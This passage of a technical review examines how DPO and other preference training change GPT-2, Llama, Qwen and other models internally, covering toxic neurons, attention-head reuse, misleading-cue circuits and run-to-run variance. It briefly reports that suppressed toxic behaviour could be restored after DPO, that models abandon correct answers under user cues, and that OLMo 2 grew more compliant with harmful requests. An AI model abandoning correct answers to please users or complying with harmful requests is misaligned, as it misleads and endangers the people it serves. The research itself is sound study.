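Lee and colleagues were able to restore the toxic behaviour after DPO, so the training had suppressed the ability without removing it.

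### Where the offset comes from

If no weight changes much, the offset must come from many small changes. Lee and colleagues compared the offset's direction with the changes in value vectors in earlier layers, and found that most of those vectors had moved in roughly the opposite direction. These changes can still produce the offset because most neurons in GPT-2 are inactive on any given prompt, and GELU gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. Multiplying a change by a negative activation reverses its direction.

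Suppose, using invented numbers, that DPO moves a neuron's value vector by −0.001 along the offset direction, and the neuron's activation is −0.1. The neuron then contributes an extra 0.0001 along the offset. Together, 10,000 such neurons would add 1.0, although no single neuron would appear to have changed.

A neuron's output can also change because its activation changes. If $m$ and $v$ are its activation and value vector before DPO, and $m'$ and $v'$ are the same quantities afterwards, then

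$$m'v' - mv = m(v' - v) + (m' - m)v'$$

The first term on the right is the effect that Lee and colleagues emphasised. The second is the effect of the neuron's new activation, which can result from changes in earlier layers as well as in its own key vector. Changing a value vector in an early layer can therefore alter activations throughout the later layers.

Their evidence leaves the size of the first term uncertain. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it doesn't measure how much of the offset the value vectors produced. They measured the offset just before a feed-forward block, where the stream already includes the output of that layer's attention heads and all earlier components. Measuring how much each earlier component's output changed along the offset would show how much of the offset came from each one.

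The explanation also depends on the type of model. The final version of the paper added Llama 2 7B, which has an extra gate on each neuron. Lee and colleagues found that DPO turned toxic neurons off in this model through their gates. Yang and colleagues later reported that 87% of GPT-2 medium's neurons had a negative average activation, but only about 50% did in each of three newer models with gates. When positive and negative activations are about equally common, moving most value vectors against the offset would not produce it, because the contributions would tend to cancel.

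Both teams suspect that DPO makes small changes across many neurons because the training penalises drift from the original model. Lee and colleagues contrast this with experiments by Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on synthetic tasks without such a penalty and found that the changes were concentrated in late layers. Yang and colleagues added a separate drift penalty to their DPO training and adjusted its strength for each model. They describe the small, widespread changes as a likely by-product of preserving what the model learned in pretraining.

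This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the comparison with Jain and colleagues changes the task as well as the penalty. The training settings may also explain part of the result. In the final version of their paper, Lee and colleagues stopped training GPT-2 after about 6,700 pairs, or about 1,700 updates of four pairs each, at a learning rate of one millionth. Their optimiser typically moves each weight by about the learning rate per update, so even a weight that always moved in the same direction would change by only about 0.002. Yang and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high and allowed up to five passes through the data, yet their value vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so small steps are a less complete explanation for their models. Training the same model with and without the penalty, at several learning rates, would separate the effect of the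 penalty from that of small steps.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

The offset account implies that the fall in the toxic neurons' activations causes the fall in toxicity. Yang and colleagues tested this by patching activations between two versions of a model instead of between two prompts. They ran the original model on the toxic prompts, but set its toxic neurons' activations to their averages after DPO. If these neurons explain the effect, the patched model should be about as non-toxic as the DPO-trained one.

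The experiments used GPT-2 medium and three larger models, with two definitions of toxic neurons. The broader definition takes the 256 neurons whose value vectors best match a toxicity probe. The narrower one keeps only those for which GPT-4o found a toxic word among the ten tokens nearest to the value vector.

In GPT-2 medium, 59 neurons met the narrower definition. Patching them reduced toxicity from 0.545 to 0.479, while DPO reduced it to 0.210. The neurons' share of the reduction is therefore

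$$\frac{0.545 - 0.479}{0.545 - 0.210} = \frac{0.066}{0.335} \approx 19.7\%$$

The table shows the same calculation for all four models.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity before DPO | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Neurons that promote toxic words | 59 | 7 | 3 | 14 |
| Toxicity after patching them | 0.479 | 0.491 | 0.487 | 0.505 |
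| Share of DPO's reduction | 19.7% | 2.0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Toxicity after patching the top 256 | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

The 2.5% to 24% range in Yang and colleagues' abstract refers to the broader definition. The paper also gives two values for Mistral's toxicity after DPO, 0.191 in the main results and 0.221 in an appendix. Using 0.221 would raise the last share in the table from 16.5% to 18.2%, which would not change the conclusion.

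An earlier workshop version from 2024, *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, attributed 31.8% of the toxicity reduction to deactivating toxic neurons, based on ablating the most toxic ones. The share depends on how researchers choose the neurons and what they replace the activations with, but the toxic neurons explained less than a third of the effect in all of these tests.

In GPT-2 medium, 59 of the 98,304 feed-forward neurons account for a fifth of the reduction in toxicity, so these few neurons are still unusually influential. The offset account described part of what happens in that model, but it was much less accurate for the three larger ones.

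### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how every feed-forward neuron's contribution to the toxicity probe changed during DPO. If $\hat{w}$ is the probe direction scaled to length 1, the reduction in one neuron's toxic contribution is

$$\Delta = (m v - m' v') \cdot \hat{w}$$

with the activations averaged over all the test prompts and 20 generated tokens for each. A positive $\Delta$ means that the neuron now writes less in the toxic direction.

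Depending on the model, between 52% and 58% of neurons had a positive $\Delta$, meaning that DPO made them push less towards toxicity. The others had a negative $\Delta$ and pushed more towards toxicity after DPO, but the reductions outweighed these increases.

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons with a positive $\Delta$ into four groups, based on whether the neuron is toxic-aligned or anti-toxic-aligned and whether its activation before DPO is positive or negative. A neuron is toxic-aligned if its value vector has a positive dot product with the probe direction, and anti-toxic-aligned if the dot product is negative. The table gives one invented neuron for each group, with a dot product of +1 or −1.

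| Group | Dot product with probe | Activation before and after | Toxic contribution before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | +1 | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.30 → 0.20 |
| Toxic-aligned, negative | +1 | −0.05 → −0.08 | −0.05 → −0.08 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned, positive | −1 | 0.20 → 0.25 | −0.20 → −0.25 |
| Anti-toxic-aligned, negative | −1 | −0.10 → −0.04 | 0.10 → 0.04 |

Toxicity falls when the activations of toxic-aligned neurons decrease or those of anti-toxic-aligned neurons increase. The offset account covers only the first row. In the last row, the neuron's value vector points away from toxicity, but its negative activation makes it a small source of toxic output, which shrinks as the activation approaches zero.

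The second row also shows why zero ablation can mislead. Setting that neuron's activation to zero raises its toxic contribution from −0.05 to 0, although its value vector is toxic-aligned. Yang and colleagues found that most of the 100 most toxic-aligned neurons in GPT-2 medium had small negative activations both before and after DPO. Zeroing more of these 100 neurons would therefore have diminishing benefits and could even increase toxicity.

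### Patching the four groups together

When the researchers patched the groups in sequence, toxicity fell at every step. The table shows the toxicity scores and F1 scores, used as a measure of general language quality. F1 compares the model's continuations of 2,000 Wikipedia sentences with the real ones, and is higher when the two share more words.

| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
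|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic-aligned, positive | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| + anti-toxic-aligned, negative | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
| + toxic-aligned, negative | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| + anti-toxic-aligned, positive | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| F1 before DPO | 0.193 | 0.225 | 0.231 | 0.221 |
| F1 after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
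| F1 after patching all four | 0.170 | 0.207 | 0.213 | 0.209 |

Yang and colleagues say that patching all four groups matches or outperforms DPO. Patching produced 121% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium and 117% in Mistral, but 94% in Gemma and 85% in Llama. It also lowered F1 by 5% to 12% from the original models' scores, while DPO changed F1 by less than 2%.

The increments in the table do not measure each group's independent importance, because a group's effect depends on which groups were patched before it. There is a clear sign of such interactions in Mistral, where patching every neuron in the first group lowered toxicity by only 0.005, while patching just the 256 neurons closest to the probe lowered it by 0.052. Those 256 can include neurons from other groups and neurons whose toxic contribution rose, so the two sets only partly overlap.

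Patching also failed to reproduce a side effect of DPO. DPO raised Llama's log perplexity on Wikipedia text from 1.94 to 2.69 (a perplexity of about 7 to 15), but patching all four groups left it at 1.94. In this study, "replicating DPO" means reproducing its toxicity score. The patched and DPO-trained models were about equally non-toxic, but that does not show that they work alike.

### The effect of choosing neurons by outcome

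The four groups together contain every neuron whose toxic contribution fell. The patch leaves out every neuron whose toxic contribution rose, which makes it more likely to reduce toxicity regardless of what DPO did.

Suppose 100 neurons split about as they do in Llama, with 53 each reducing the toxic contribution by 1 and 47 each increasing it by 1. The net reduction is 6. Patching only the 53 that reduce it would give a reduction of 53, almost nine times as much. Even if training had changed every activation at random, about half the neurons would have a positive $\Delta$, and patching only that half would probably lower toxicity.

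Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed during DPO and how closely its value vector matched the probe, with coefficients from 0.001 to 0.004. They conclude that the shifts are "largely random". A correlation this low gives little reason to think that DPO adjusts neurons according to the four groups, although even a very weak tendency can add up to a real net change across hundreds of thousands of neurons.

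A useful control would be to shift the original model's activations by random amounts of the same size as DPO's shifts, select the neurons whose toxic contribution fell, and patch only those. If toxicity then fell as much as it did in the actual experiment, the four-group result would provide little evidence about DPO's effects.

Selecting neurons by how their activations changed cannot explain all of the results. Patching the neurons whose toxic contribution had risen increased toxicity in all four models, for example from 0.496 to 0.536 in Llama, so movements along the probe direction do affect toxic output. In GPT-2 medium the score rose to 0.853, but this is hard to interpret because the text was badly damaged, with log perplexity rising from 3.08 to 6.05. The selection problem also doesn't affect the result for the small sets of toxic neurons, because the researchers chose those neurons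 by their value vectors instead.

### Reducing toxicity without DPO's activations

Yang and colleagues also devised an edit that uses no information from the DPO-trained model. They divided the neurons into the same four types by the signs of their dot products and original activations. They then took the 55% of neurons of each type that best matched the probe and changed their activations by 1% in whichever direction reduces toxicity.

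| | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity after DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Toxicity after the edit | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.216 | 0.125 |
| F1 after DPO | 0.195 | 0.221 | 0.228 | 0.223 |
| F1 after the edit | 0.183 | 0.196 | 0.210 | 0.202 |

The edit reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in every model, but its F1 score was 6% to 11% lower than DPO's. A variant replaced the probe with the difference between the average embeddings of five swear words and five friendly words, such as "thanks" and "peace". With the same settings, this variant reduced toxicity less than DPO in all four models, but editing 60% of the neurons instead of 55% made it beat DPO in Gemma and Mistral.

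The edit is good evidence that many tiny, coordinated changes can greatly reduce toxicity, even if no single neuron changes much. It is weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because every change in the edit pushes against the toxic direction, while nearly half of DPO's changes push towards it. The edit makes the proposed mechanism plausible but doesn't show that training produces it.

DPO makes small changes throughout the network, and Yang and colleagues argue that if safety depends on these shifts, small disturbances almost anywhere could weaken it. The patching results are compatible with this, but they come from deliberately chosen sets of neurons. Random disturbances of various sizes would better test how fragile the shifts are.

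### One direction for toxicity

Whether a neuron counts as toxic-aligned or anti-toxic-aligned depends on a single probe direction per model. The probes correctly classified 91% to 96% of held-out comments, and subtracting them reduced toxic output, so they identify something relevant to toxicity. But toxicity includes insults, swearing and sexual content, which need not all lie along one direction.

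Yang and colleagues extracted three perpendicular directions from 128 toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium. One corresponded mainly to strong swear words, one to milder insults and one to sexual terms. About 74.7% of the value vectors were toxic-aligned on at least one direction and anti-toxic-aligned on another. DPO moved 74.3% of neurons towards toxicity on one direction and away from it on another. The team judged that this made coherent groups impossible to identify and went back to the single probe.

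Those percentages are almost exactly what chance would produce. If each neuron's signs on the three directions were independent coin tosses, all three would agree 25% of the time and conflict the other 75%. This suggests that most neurons have no particular relationship with toxicity, and that their small positive or negative dot products with the probe are mostly accidental. Perhaps only the minority with large dot products should be called "toxic" or "anti-toxic". The other neurons can still affect the output together, because their small contributions add up.

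Lee and colleagues also used their GPT-2 probe to guide PPLM when generating the rejected responses. DPO then trained the model to avoid text produced by pushing along the probe's direction, which may have made that direction more important in these experiments than it would be with naturally occurring toxic text. Training on rejected responses written by people and repeating the neuron analysis would show how much this matters.

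A fixed probe can also become a worse fit during training. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six preference-training methods across three model architectures and found that DPO often rotated or weakened the internal features that distinguish preferred from rejected responses. This made the two harder for a linear classifier to separate. If the same happened to toxicity, a lower reading on the original probe could partly reflect a rotated representation instead of a weaker one. Fitting a second probe after DPO and comparing its direction with the first would test this. The result would bear on the attribution of the fall in toxic output to particular neurons, which depends on the probe, but not on the measured fall itself.

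### Average activations and missing attention heads

Patching with average activations can exaggerate a neuron's effect. Suppose a toxic neuron has an activation of 1.0 on one token in 20 and zero on the others, and DPO reduces the peak to 0.6. The average after DPO is 0.03. Setting the neuron to 0.03 on every token removes the peak completely, although DPO removed only 40% of it. This error would probably overstate how much of DPO's effect comes from the small sets of toxic neurons, which strengthens the conclusion that they do not explain most of it.

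The same problem makes the results for the four groups harder to interpret, because the patch affects more than half of all feed-forward neurons. Holding so many neurons constant might explain the fall in F1. However, log perplexity stayed almost unchanged, which would be surprising if half the neurons had stopped responding to the text. Anyone building on the result should check in the released code whether the patch sets activations to an average or shifts them by an average amount. Patching in averages from the original model would be a useful control, since any effect it had could not be due to DPO.

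The patches also leave out attention heads, whose weights DPO changed slightly. Changes in attention could explain some of the 15% of Llama's reduction that the four groups did not reproduce. A few results point towards feed-forward blocks. In GPT-2 medium, Lee and colleagues took 295 prompts that originally led to the same swear word and applied the logit lens to each layer. The steps that promoted the word most were all in feed-forward blocks, and they promoted it far less after DPO. But attention heads can also contribute by supplying the information those blocks respond to, and the logit lens would not show this.

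Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, compared internal activity on toxic and neutral prompts in five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and found signs of toxicity in both attention and feed-forward blocks. The strongest signals were in the early layers of TinyLlama and the later layers of Llama-3.2-3B, with similar patterns in both kinds of block. Editing only the feed-forward blocks lowered the rate of unsafe output by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B, while editing only attention raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. They suggest that disrupting attention may have triggered refusals that the safety classifier labelled as toxic.

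That possibility is one reason to use more than one classifier. Beniwal and Singh used two and concluded that relying on a single classifier systematically underestimates toxicity, while each of the DPO studies relied on one. Beniwal and Singh also compared different prompts in the same model, so their results show where toxic text produces different activity, but not which components DPO changed. Finding which attention heads DPO changed requires comparing the same heads before and after preference training.

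## How preference optimisation changes attention heads and circuits

Preference training could change a model's behaviour by building new circuits or by adjusting how the model uses existing ones. The toxicity experiments pointed to adjustment in feed-forward neurons, since DPO barely changed their value vectors. Gupta and Gupta (2026) ran the most direct test for attention heads in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*. They trained copies of one model in nine ways and compared the most important heads before and after training.

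### When the prompt contradicts memory

The study examines what a model does when its prompt contradicts a fact it learned in training. Given "The capital of Australia is Sydney. The capital of Australia is", a model that follows the prompt continues with "Sydney", while one that relies on memory continues with "Canberra". Developers often want a model to follow the prompt, for example when the prompt contains a document newer than the training data.

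Gupta and Gupta first tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on a dataset of facts called CounterFact without giving it any context, and kept the 1,089 facts it knew. They then put a false statement before each question. If $c$ answers follow the prompt and $m$ follow memory, the update rate is

$$\frac{c}{c + m}$$

They trained one copy of the model with DPO, using 4,500 preference pairs from ConFiQA, another dataset of such conflicts. They used supervised fine-tuning for three copies, one trained mostly on conflicts and another on none, and GRPO for the other five. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers from the model and reinforces those with above-average rewards.

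The update rate on CounterFact rose from 0.558 to 0.646 with DPO and to 0.620 with SFT on conflicts, while no GRPO version exceeded 0.595. These figures do not isolate the effect of the training objective, because four of the five GRPO versions trained on ordinary questions without deliberate conflicts.

The next table shows DPO's effect on three test sets. Only ConFiQA matches the preference pairs, so the other two are out of distribution relative to those pairs.

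| Test set | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 0.586 | 0.964 |
| CounterFact | 0.558 | 0.646 |
| FaithEval (multiple choice) | 0.684 | 0.716 |

The gain was 0.38 on familiar conflicts but only about 0.09 and 0.03 on the others. Four other models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, also reached at least 0.94 on ConFiQA after DPO. Two of these were also tested on FaithEval, where the gain was about 0.05.

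### Knocking out every head

To find the heads responsible for this behaviour, Gupta and Gupta ablated each of the model's 336 attention heads in turn at the last token position and measured the change in the logit difference between the two answers. They did this for the starting model and six of the trained ones, then compared the eight heads with the largest effects.

Seven of the starting model's top eight heads stayed in the top eight after DPO, and three more DPO runs with different seeds gave the same count. Two random sets of eight heads from 336 would share 0.19 heads on average. The overlap was eight out of eight in the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen, which has 576 heads, and seven out of eight in the 7-billion-parameter version, which has 784.

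A high overlap would mean little if the same heads mattered for every task, so the researchers ran the same search on a fact-recall task as a control. Its top eight heads included none of the eight conflict heads. Removing the conflict heads reduced the logit difference by 6.76 on the conflict task and reversed 84% of the answers. On the recall task, it reduced the logit difference by 0.35 and reversed fewer than 1%. The separation was less complete for the recall heads. Removing them reduced the logit difference by 6.79 on the recall task and by 1.90 on the conflict task.

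This is good evidence that DPO did not replace the heads the model already used. It doesn't explain why DPO helped more than the other methods, because SFT without conflicts also preserved seven of the eight heads, and a GRPO version that gained almost nothing preserved all eight. The same heads can also remain important while responding to different information, as happened on the harder indirect-object prompts.

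Most of the eight heads are not induction heads, even though the task involves repeating something from the prompt. Only one is among the model's ten strongest induction heads, and the two with the largest effects rank 188th and 333rd out of 336 in induction strength.

### Steering along a direction found before training

Gupta and Gupta also looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates the two kinds of answer. Using only the starting model, they averaged the stream at the last token over cases where the model followed the prompt, and subtracted the average over cases where it followed memory:

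$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{prompt}} - \bar{h}_{\text{memory}}$$

They added a multiple of $d$ to the starting model's residual stream to see whether it would follow the prompt more often. They also subtracted a multiple of $d$ from the trained models' residual streams to see whether those models would follow the prompt less often. The table shows the share of known ConFiQA questions on which each model gave only the prompt's answer. The controls used random directions of the same length.

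| Model | Change | Using $d$ | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, before training | Add | 0.569 | 0.460 |
| Qwen 1.5B, after DPO | Subtract | 0.425 | 0.701 |
| Qwen 1.5B, after SFT on conflicts | Subtract | 0.267 | 0.672 |
| Qwen 3B, after DPO | Subtract | 0.493 | 0.655 |
| Qwen 7B, after DPO | Subtract | 0.526 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after DPO, layer 15 | Subtract | 0.595 | 0.792 |
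| Llama-3.2-3B, after DPO, layer 21 | Subtract | 0.780 | 0.798 |

Only the last result was not statistically significant (p = 0.375). DPO had still worked in this model, raising its update rate on ConFiQA from 0.492 to 0.980, so the null result is specific to the intervention layer. An analyst who tested only layer 21 would have wrongly concluded that the direction did not matter in Llama.

Adding the direction shows that the starting model could already follow the prompt more often. Without any intervention, it did so on 46.7% of the questions, compared with 75.9% for the DPO model on the same questions. Steering therefore reproduced

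$$\frac{0.569 - 0.467}{0.759 - 0.467} \approx 35\%$$

of DPO's gain. A stronger push reproduced 40% but exceeded the researchers' limit on side effects. Rewording the prompt did nearly as well as the weaker push. When they presented the false statement as something "Bob said" and asked for Bob's opinion, the model followed it 55.5% of the time.

The subtraction results are weaker evidence about what DPO changed. Subtracting $d$ reduced the DPO model's score to 0.425, below the starting model's 0.467, and reduced the score after SFT to 0.267. (The sets of known questions differ slightly between models.) The direction seems to matter for following the prompt in general, so subtracting it would probably also reduce the behaviour in an untrained model. A more specific test would reset the DPO model's position along $d$ to its value before training, removing only what DPO added.

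Some of the fall also came from answers that did not clearly choose either side. These made up 41% of the DPO model's answers with $d$ subtracted, compared with 27% in the random control. The update rate excludes such answers, so it can badly distort a comparison when an intervention makes them more common. Correcting for this changed one measured effect from −0.040 to −0.162.

The direction stayed stable during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.968 to the original when recalculated at each checkpoint. The model had already reached an update rate of 0.932 on ConFiQA after 160 of 800 steps. Gupta and Gupta acknowledge that these results do not rule out new computation elsewhere in the network. Their search covered attention heads but not feed-forward blocks.

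Two methods that use less compute failed to find the relevant changes. The first, direct attribution of the direction to individual components, selected late components that included none of the eight important heads in any of four models. Removing these components had no more effect than removing random ones. The second, measuring the size of the weight changes, ranked both SFT controls above both DPO models.

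### One circuit behind several biases

In the audit, "pre-existing" means present in an instruction-tuned model, so earlier fine-tuning might have created the heads. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, went back to pretrained models to study another behaviour, in which a model gives up a correct multiple-choice answer because of a misleading cue. They used four types of cue:

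- a user who suggests a wrong answer
- a fake earlier answer attributed to the model
- an irrelevant fact about a wrong option
- an earlier example that gives the same question a wrong label

The researchers ranked attention heads by how often resetting a head to its output without the cue restored the right answer. Resetting the top eight together reversed 69% to 92% of the changed answers in three instruction-tuned models, pooled over the four types of cue, while random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. To check whether the same heads were shared across cue types, the researchers left out one type when selecting heads. In the two models tested, the selected heads still reversed 60% to 98% of the errors caused by the omitted type. In Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was more spread out, and eight heads reversed only 44%.

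Pretrained models also followed the cues when given the questions as plain text. On matched questions in this format, instruction tuning significantly reduced the cues' effect in four of six models. Testing both versions in chat format is misleading because most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format even without a cue, so there are few correct answers for a cue to change.

To test whether post-training had built the behaviour into the heads' weights, the researchers copied the pretrained query and output weights of six important heads into tuned models. In Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the rate of following cues was 0.80 before this change and 0.81 to 0.82 after. The heads still received inputs from the tuned model's other layers, so post-training could have changed the behaviour through those inputs. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none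 containing cues, was enough to produce cue-following in chat format. The eight heads found in Meta's instruct model accounted for 54% to 73% of the resulting errors.

The study says less about DPO than about the reinforcement learning that follows it. Between the DPO checkpoint and the final checkpoint, the effect of cues grew in 12 of 13 tests on Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 models. The researchers then swapped attention patterns between the two checkpoints in six middle layers, leaving each checkpoint's weights unchanged. If $S$ is how much a cue raises the probability of the wrong option, the share of the difference that the swap transfers is

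$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

For suggested answers, $M$ was between 0.61 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B, whichever checkpoint received the other's patterns. Some random sets of layers in Tulu had a similar effect. Gupta and colleagues traced this to a layer containing an important head. When they excluded that layer, the six middle layers, and the layers containing the heads that attend to the cued option, all the remaining random sets transferred less than 0.3.

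This is good evidence that the last stage of training changes how models use existing attention heads. The only reported comparison of a model before and after DPO is for Zephyr, where the effect of cues rose by 0.049, which was not significant. It is therefore still unclear whether DPO itself adjusts this circuit.

The circuit also explained much less outside multiple-choice questions. On open questions, resetting its heads reversed 15.6% of the changed answers in Gemma-2-2b, compared with 1.3% to 7.1% for random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, resetting the circuit's heads reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set. The two studies share a first author, so independent replication would strengthen the case for reuse.

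### Comparing SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning

Researchers have also compared whole networks before and after training instead of following one behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (Zhang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compares four pairs of models on mathematics problems, each pair being a supervised model and a further-trained version of it. Three of the further-trained versions were trained with online reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from answers it generates during training, and the fourth with DPO.

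Each connection's importance score comes from a form of attribution patching that approximates the effect of setting the connection to zero. The two measures are the average absolute score and the entropy of the scores, which is higher when the scores are more varied. The table shows results for the longest excerpts of the models' answers. The fourth pair, trained with GRPO, has results only for shorter excerpts, where both measures also rose.

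| Model and further training | Average score, GSM8K | Average score, College Math | Entropy, GSM8K | Entropy, College Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math, GRPO | +13% | +2% | 0.137 → 0.323 | 0.253 → 0.283 |
| Mistral, PPO | +20% | +16% | 0.169 → 0.266 | 0.268 → 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5, DPO | −1% | −5% | 0.114 → 0.128 | 0.111 → 0.105 |

DPO had little effect on average scores, and its effect on entropy depended on the dataset. But it consistently reduced a third measure, how far a few very large scores dominate the rest. Online reinforcement learning also reduced this measure for the longer excerpts. Zhang and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker changes to its relatively static data. They think online methods activate underused connections by continually sampling new answers.

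That explanation is plausible, but DPO appears in only one model family, so the difference could come from the model instead. The DPO version was also trained iteratively, which can refresh the preference data between rounds. Zhang and colleagues report that varying the sampling temperature in online reinforcement learning gave results consistent with their explanation. A more direct test would train the same supervised model with both methods on the same problems.

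The scores may also reflect the model's confidence rather than changes in the circuit, because they depend on the gradient of the loss on the model's own answer. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$, so its size is 0.1 when $p$ is 0.90 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. A model that became less confident could therefore have higher scores throughout the network without using any new connections.

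*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues, 2026), a study without DPO, shows how much such comparisons depend on how a circuit is defined. It used learned masks to select 297 of the 576 attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the model's circuit for science questions. The circuit found after SFT contained 52% of those heads, and the one found after further reinforcement learning contained 68%. But the SFT circuit included 46% of all the model's heads, so a random selection of the same size would also have contained about 46% of the original circuit. This is compatible with the much higher overlap in the context-grounding audit, because a model's strongest heads can stay the same while many weaker ones enter or leave the circuit. Repeating the mask search on an unchanged model would show how much of this movement comes from the search itself.

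The location of a circuit also depends on the model family. A 2026 comparison of refusals used ORPO, another method that trains on preference pairs but needs no frozen reference model. The researchers trained three base models with SFT and separately with ORPO, using the same data, then patched components to see which affected refusal:

- **Llama-3.1-8B:** an attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect after SFT, while after ORPO the effects were spread across feed-forward blocks.
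- **Gemma-2-9B:** the effects were spread fairly evenly across heads and feed-forward blocks after either method.
- **Qwen3-8B:** feed-forward blocks in the upper layers dominated after either method.

The results across the three models don't support a general claim that preference training moves refusal from attention to feed-forward blocks, although the Llama results alone might suggest it. The locations found with ORPO may not hold for DPO, even in the same models, because the two methods use different losses.

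### How much two runs of the same recipe differ

Most of these comparisons use one trained model per method, so it is hard to separate the effect of the method from chance differences between runs. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training Qwen3-1.7B four times with SFT and four times with DPO, changing the random seed each time. They used a sparse autoencoder to find pairs of features, one in layer 14 and one in layer 22, that were active together on 500 text samples. They kept the 10,000 most strongly linked pairs in each model and defined the distance between two models as one minus the Jaccard index of their sets of pairs.

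| Training | Distance from the base model | Distance between two runs | Runs outside the normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 29 steps | 0.0571–0.0615 | 0.0344–0.0381 | 5 of 5 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0317–0.0336 | 0.0298–0.0325 | 3 of 4 |
| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0317–0.0356 | 0.0303–0.0334 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0317–0.0367 | 0.0294–0.0329 | 3 of 4 |

The last column counts runs that were further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. The SFT count includes a fifth run from before the seeded ones. SFT clearly passes this test. But two DPO runs differ from each other almost as much as either differs from the base model, so a single comparison before and after DPO could be mostly noise.

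After 29 steps, all the SFT runs had moved further from the base model than any DPO run. If the two methods were equivalent, the chance of four runs of one method all moving further than four of the other would be

$$2 \times \frac{4!\,4!}{8!} = \frac{1}{35}$$

This is evidence that the two training recipes have different effects, but their objectives may not be the cause, because the DPO runs used a learning rate ten times lower.

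DPO's changes may not all have been random, even though DPO failed the range test. Two runs that changed completely different links would be about twice as far from each other as from the base model. The DPO runs were about as far from each other as from the base model, which implies that roughly half of the links changed by one run also changed in another. Some of this overlap could come from links near the cut-off, which any small disturbance might add or remove.

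With four runs, the range test cannot give a p-value below 1/5, however large the effect, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 runs. Chen and colleagues also found that rebuilding a model's links on a different type of GPU changed them by about as much as changing the seed did. After finding this, they withdrew an earlier claim that DPO's effect grew with the number of steps.

They also caution that the set of features active together can change without a change in mechanism. Interventions on features specific to the SFT model gave mixed results, and relative to features specific to the base model, those features often mattered less after SFT than before it. The overlap of important heads in the context-grounding audit is better supported, because it comes from ablation and held across four DPO runs. The steering results in that audit used only one run per model.

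### Does alignment sit in the middle layers?

In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) claims that preference training acts mainly through a few middle layers. Using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected responses, Chaudhury copied activations from the instruct version of Llama-3.2-1B into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this changed the difference in log-probability between the preferred and rejected responses. Copying activations in the middle layers had the largest effects.

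The experiment cannot isolate DPO's contribution because it includes no checkpoint from immediately before or after a DPO stage. A figure labels the instruct model "DPO", but the methods description attributes its training to supervised fine-tuning. The pattern could also come from learning the chat format or from any other difference between the two models.

The supporting analysis is also weak. Chaudhury used a regression that sets the coefficients of less useful predictors to zero, and only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, of −0.18. This means a larger difference between the two models' activations at layer 8 predicted a smaller gain from patching. This type of regression may also keep one layer and discard its neighbours when they carry similar information, which would make a broad effect look concentrated in one layer.

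The small effects in late layers are surprising too. If a patch replaces the full residual stream after a late layer, the few remaining layers should produce nearly the same output as the instruct model, so the effect should be large. Small late effects may mean that the patches replaced only part of the stream. A reliable peak in the middle layers would show where copied activations have the most influence, but not where training changed the weights. The toxicity studies found small changes throughout the network after DPO.

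A better test would use checkpoints from before and after DPO, several runs of each, and more than one behaviour. The cue study comes closest. It found that six middle layers accounted for most of a difference between successive checkpoints, but that difference arose after DPO, and the main result covered only suggested answers.

### Behaviour traced to data instead of components

Unwanted effects of DPO can be traced to training data as well as to model components. When OLMo 2 developed a tendency to comply with harmful requests during its DPO stage, researchers traced the behaviour to the data rather than to attention heads or feed-forward blocks. Tracing behaviour to data can help developers decide which preference pairs to remove or change, but it does not show how the model produces the harmful answers. Researchers might be able to connect the data to the components it affected by training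 one version of the model with the suspect pairs and one without them, then patching components between the two.

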